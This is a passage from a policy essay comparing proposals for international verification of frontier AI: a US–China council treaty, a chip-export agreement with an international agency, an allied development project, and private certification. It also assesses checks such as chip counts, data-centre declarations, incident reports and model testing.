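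Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to agree only if their leaders come to see the danger as extreme. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025, and that the United States would give up its lead. China would gain a veto equal to America's and an end to a race in which it is behind, so the offer is better for Beijing than for Washington. A president who boasts of being a year or more ahead would agree only if he feared the technology more than he feared China. The draft therefore proceeds in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, which would require Washington to give up much less.

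### Inspections in exchange for chips

A state could also accept inspections to get something in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with approved rules for frontier AI be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

The arrangement would begin with domestic law. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run and later have to submit a risk assessment, as nuclear plant operators must. Large data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers used their chips. Independent testers would examine models before release, and regulators could eventually refuse to permit it.

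An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and monitor safeguards. It could grow out of the network of national testing institutes, starting with model evaluations and later trying out audits of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce compliance by denying advanced chips to countries the agency had not certified. The agreement would start with a registry and a unique identity number for each chip, then add records of each change of owner and random audits.

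Chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country that refused inspections would therefore struggle to find another source.

The plan gives Washington a reason to take part, since it could extend export controls the United States already uses. It could also appeal to Beijing, since the controls are a major Chinese grievance, but Washington has kept them out of the two countries' AI talks. China is also developing its own chip industry, and as its chips improve, it would give up less for foreign ones.

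Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024, when Biden's executive order still required reports on large training runs and the network of AI safety institutes had not yet met. The United States has since rescinded the order and rejected new global governance structures. The technical steps could still work, but the proposed agency no longer has an American regulatory system to build on.

The same paper outlines a plan for the United States, its allies and companies to carry out frontier training together at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot, increase investment gradually and then bring in the remaining private projects. Allied governments would learn about the models as partners, without having to send inspectors to someone else's laboratory.

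Cost is one argument for sharing. Belfield calculates that by 2030 a single training run could need five gigawatts of power and facilities costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But as long as American companies can raise the money themselves, the US government has little financial reason to share control. The project would also do little to resolve the rivalry with China, which would be outside it. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final stage and expects the project to be less adversarial than a national one, but the Chinese government might see little difference between the two.

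### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers an alternative to both a treaty and a central regulator. The government would license several private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and in return for meeting the standard, a developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

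The certifiers could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, since companies might otherwise choose the most lenient certifier. He also prefers to regulate whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. A certifier could then examine internal models and working practices that a test of one released product would miss.

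This design is probably the easiest for Washington to accept. It resembles the external auditing in September's White House accord but gives companies a clearer reason to cooperate, which is protection from lawsuits. That protection would be worth little if courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse.

The proposal creates no international access, and it offers Beijing nothing because it concerns a country's own courts and companies. An international body could benefit if governments required certifiers to publish their findings and use comparable tests, but a foreign government would still have to trust a certifier that another state had licensed.

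| Design | Who would grant access | What outsiders could examine | How it would protect secrets | Why Washington and Beijing might agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Companies; UN members would negotiate the rest | Models before release, in unspecified depth | Not specified | Shared fear of serious incidents; neither was an original signatory |
| US–China council (Scher and colleagues) | Member states, under a treaty | Training code, data, models, chips and researchers | Supervised reading, access logs, lighter checks at sensitive sites | Fear of catastrophe, and a veto for each |
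| International agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | States, through domestic law | Risk assessments, models, chip use and data centres | Anonymised usage reports | Washington keeps control of chip exports; Beijing could buy better chips |
| Allied development project (Belfield) | Partner governments and companies | The joint project, from the inside | Heavy security at shared sites | Washington could share costs; Beijing gains little at first |
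| Private certification (Ball) | Companies that opt in | A company's models and safety practices | Domestic certifiers under government oversight | Washington avoids a global regulator; Beijing has no role |

### What modest checks could detect

An international body could start with checks that reveal much less than these treaties would require. Incident reports are the least intrusive, because they don't require inspectors to visit a site. Governments would agree on what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity. Developers would report the time, the type of system, the harm and whether they had contained the problem, and the body would look for patterns across countries.

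Incident reports from developers can expose a danger that several companies have encountered separately. They can't reveal incidents that a developer failed to notice or decided not to report. The method is fairly mature, since EU law already requires such reports, though those from OpenAI and Anthropic have been incomplete.

Each government would declare the locations and computing capacity of its major data centres, to show where large-scale training could take place. Analysts would compare the list with satellite images, power infrastructure and supply records, then ask the government about any differences.

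Scher and colleagues think that a site with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Finding the largest sites requires no new technology, and many are already publicly known. A UN body without its own intelligence service would find fewer of the smaller ones. Even a complete list would not show what a data centre was doing or how capable its models were.

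Chip counts would test whether the declarations were accurate. The operator would register the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Inspectors would choose some at random and compare them with the register and the manufacturer's sales records, without reading any files. If, for example, 1% of the chips in a large building did not match the register, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.99^300).

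Even a perfect match between the chips counted and the records would not reveal chips in other buildings or what the counted chips had computed. Counting is simple, but records for chips already sold may be incomplete. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects new chips to be considerably easier to track, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Devices inside the chips could eventually report their location. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress in the year after it appeared.

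Other instruments could indicate how a data centre uses its chips. With current methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could look for training by measuring network traffic, electricity and heat. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded questions to random chips. A late answer suggests that a chip is busy but reveals nothing about the work it is doing. These methods could reveal large-scale training without exposing the model, but they are less mature than counting. Barnett warns that monitoring devices must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before states can rely on them to monitor each other.

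Tests in the developer's own facility reveal more about a model but carry a higher risk of exposing secrets. The developer and the tester would first agree on which dangers to test for, which version of the model to use and what the tester may publish. The developer would keep the weights, and the tester would receive the model's answers or only the scores. A digital fingerprint of the weights could later show whether the developer had changed them, but not whether its staff were using a different model.

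Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to find a dangerous capability does not prove that the model is safe. National institutes already run similar tests, which makes testing the most mature way to study a model directly. Methods for interpreting the results are less developed, since benchmarks often miss important capabilities and nobody has reliable thresholds for danger, as Barnett notes.

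An international body looking for secret projects would learn more from data-centre declarations and chip counts, but to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, it would need to test the model. It could start either kind of check without waiting for a treaty that limits AI development, provided the host government and the companies agreed.

### Objections to the designs

The US–China council would give two countries special privileges. A French company could need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model in Paris, even though France would have no vote on the council. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers and that a small council can act quickly. They would let the council add members and invite other states to its debates.

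This is a stronger reason to give Washington and Beijing a veto than to deny every other government a vote. The IAEA's board, which the paper cites as a model, has 35 member states. An AI council could include elected members and still let the United States and China block decisions. It would be slower, but other governments would have more reason to accept its inspectors.

States outside the system could lose access to advanced chips as well as influence, since both Belfield's chip agreement and the US–China draft would cut off their supply. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres abroad. That would make chips easier to monitor, but it would leave many developing countries dependent on foreign suppliers, the opposite of the technological independence China promises them.

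Supporters can answer that any state may join, and that membership would bring chips and protection from a dangerous race. This is reasonable if joining is affordable and suppliers cannot easily cut a member off. After the suspension of Fable 5, few governments would accept an informal promise of access. A chip agreement would need to guarantee supplies to members that comply and help those without their own regulators.

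Leakage is a bigger problem for the United States and China, since inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may expose too much. A Chinese inspector who read an American laboratory's training code could learn valuable methods without copying a file. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider an uncontrolled race worse. They point to the START nuclear arms treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring. But model weights are easier to steal than missiles, so it would be safer to start with chip counts and supervised tests, and to leave inspection of training code and weights until much later, if ever.

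Any rule that relies on a fixed amount of computing is threatened by technical change, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A forbidden model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in about 13 months at the faster one. The US–China draft would then require no permission to train it.

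Under the draft, the director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the council would have to approve the change within 30 days. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient. Such a ban would be hard to enforce and would restrict much ordinary computer science. Enforcement would be even harder if AI systems did the research, because keeping track of a few thousand experts would no longer be enough. METR's finding that AI assistance explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this problem has already begun. Ball's focus on companies avoids some of the trouble with fixed limits, but it would miss a capable developer that chose not to join.

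Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Chips may spread too widely to track, and governments can't make developers forget a more efficient training method. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't reliably prove to another state that it has deleted every copy. Barnett thinks a government can reverse its refusal to accept verification, so American opposition today need not be permanent. But by the time Washington accepted verification, inspections might need to be far more intrusive, or might no longer work.

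Barnett also helped write the US–China draft, so his paper is not independent support for it. He acknowledges that nobody knows where the point of no return is, which makes his warning hard to test. Still, even a government that never wanted a treaty would benefit from his first recommendations, which are to record where its advanced chips are, require developers to report incidents and new capabilities, and exchange the locations of major data centres with its rivals.
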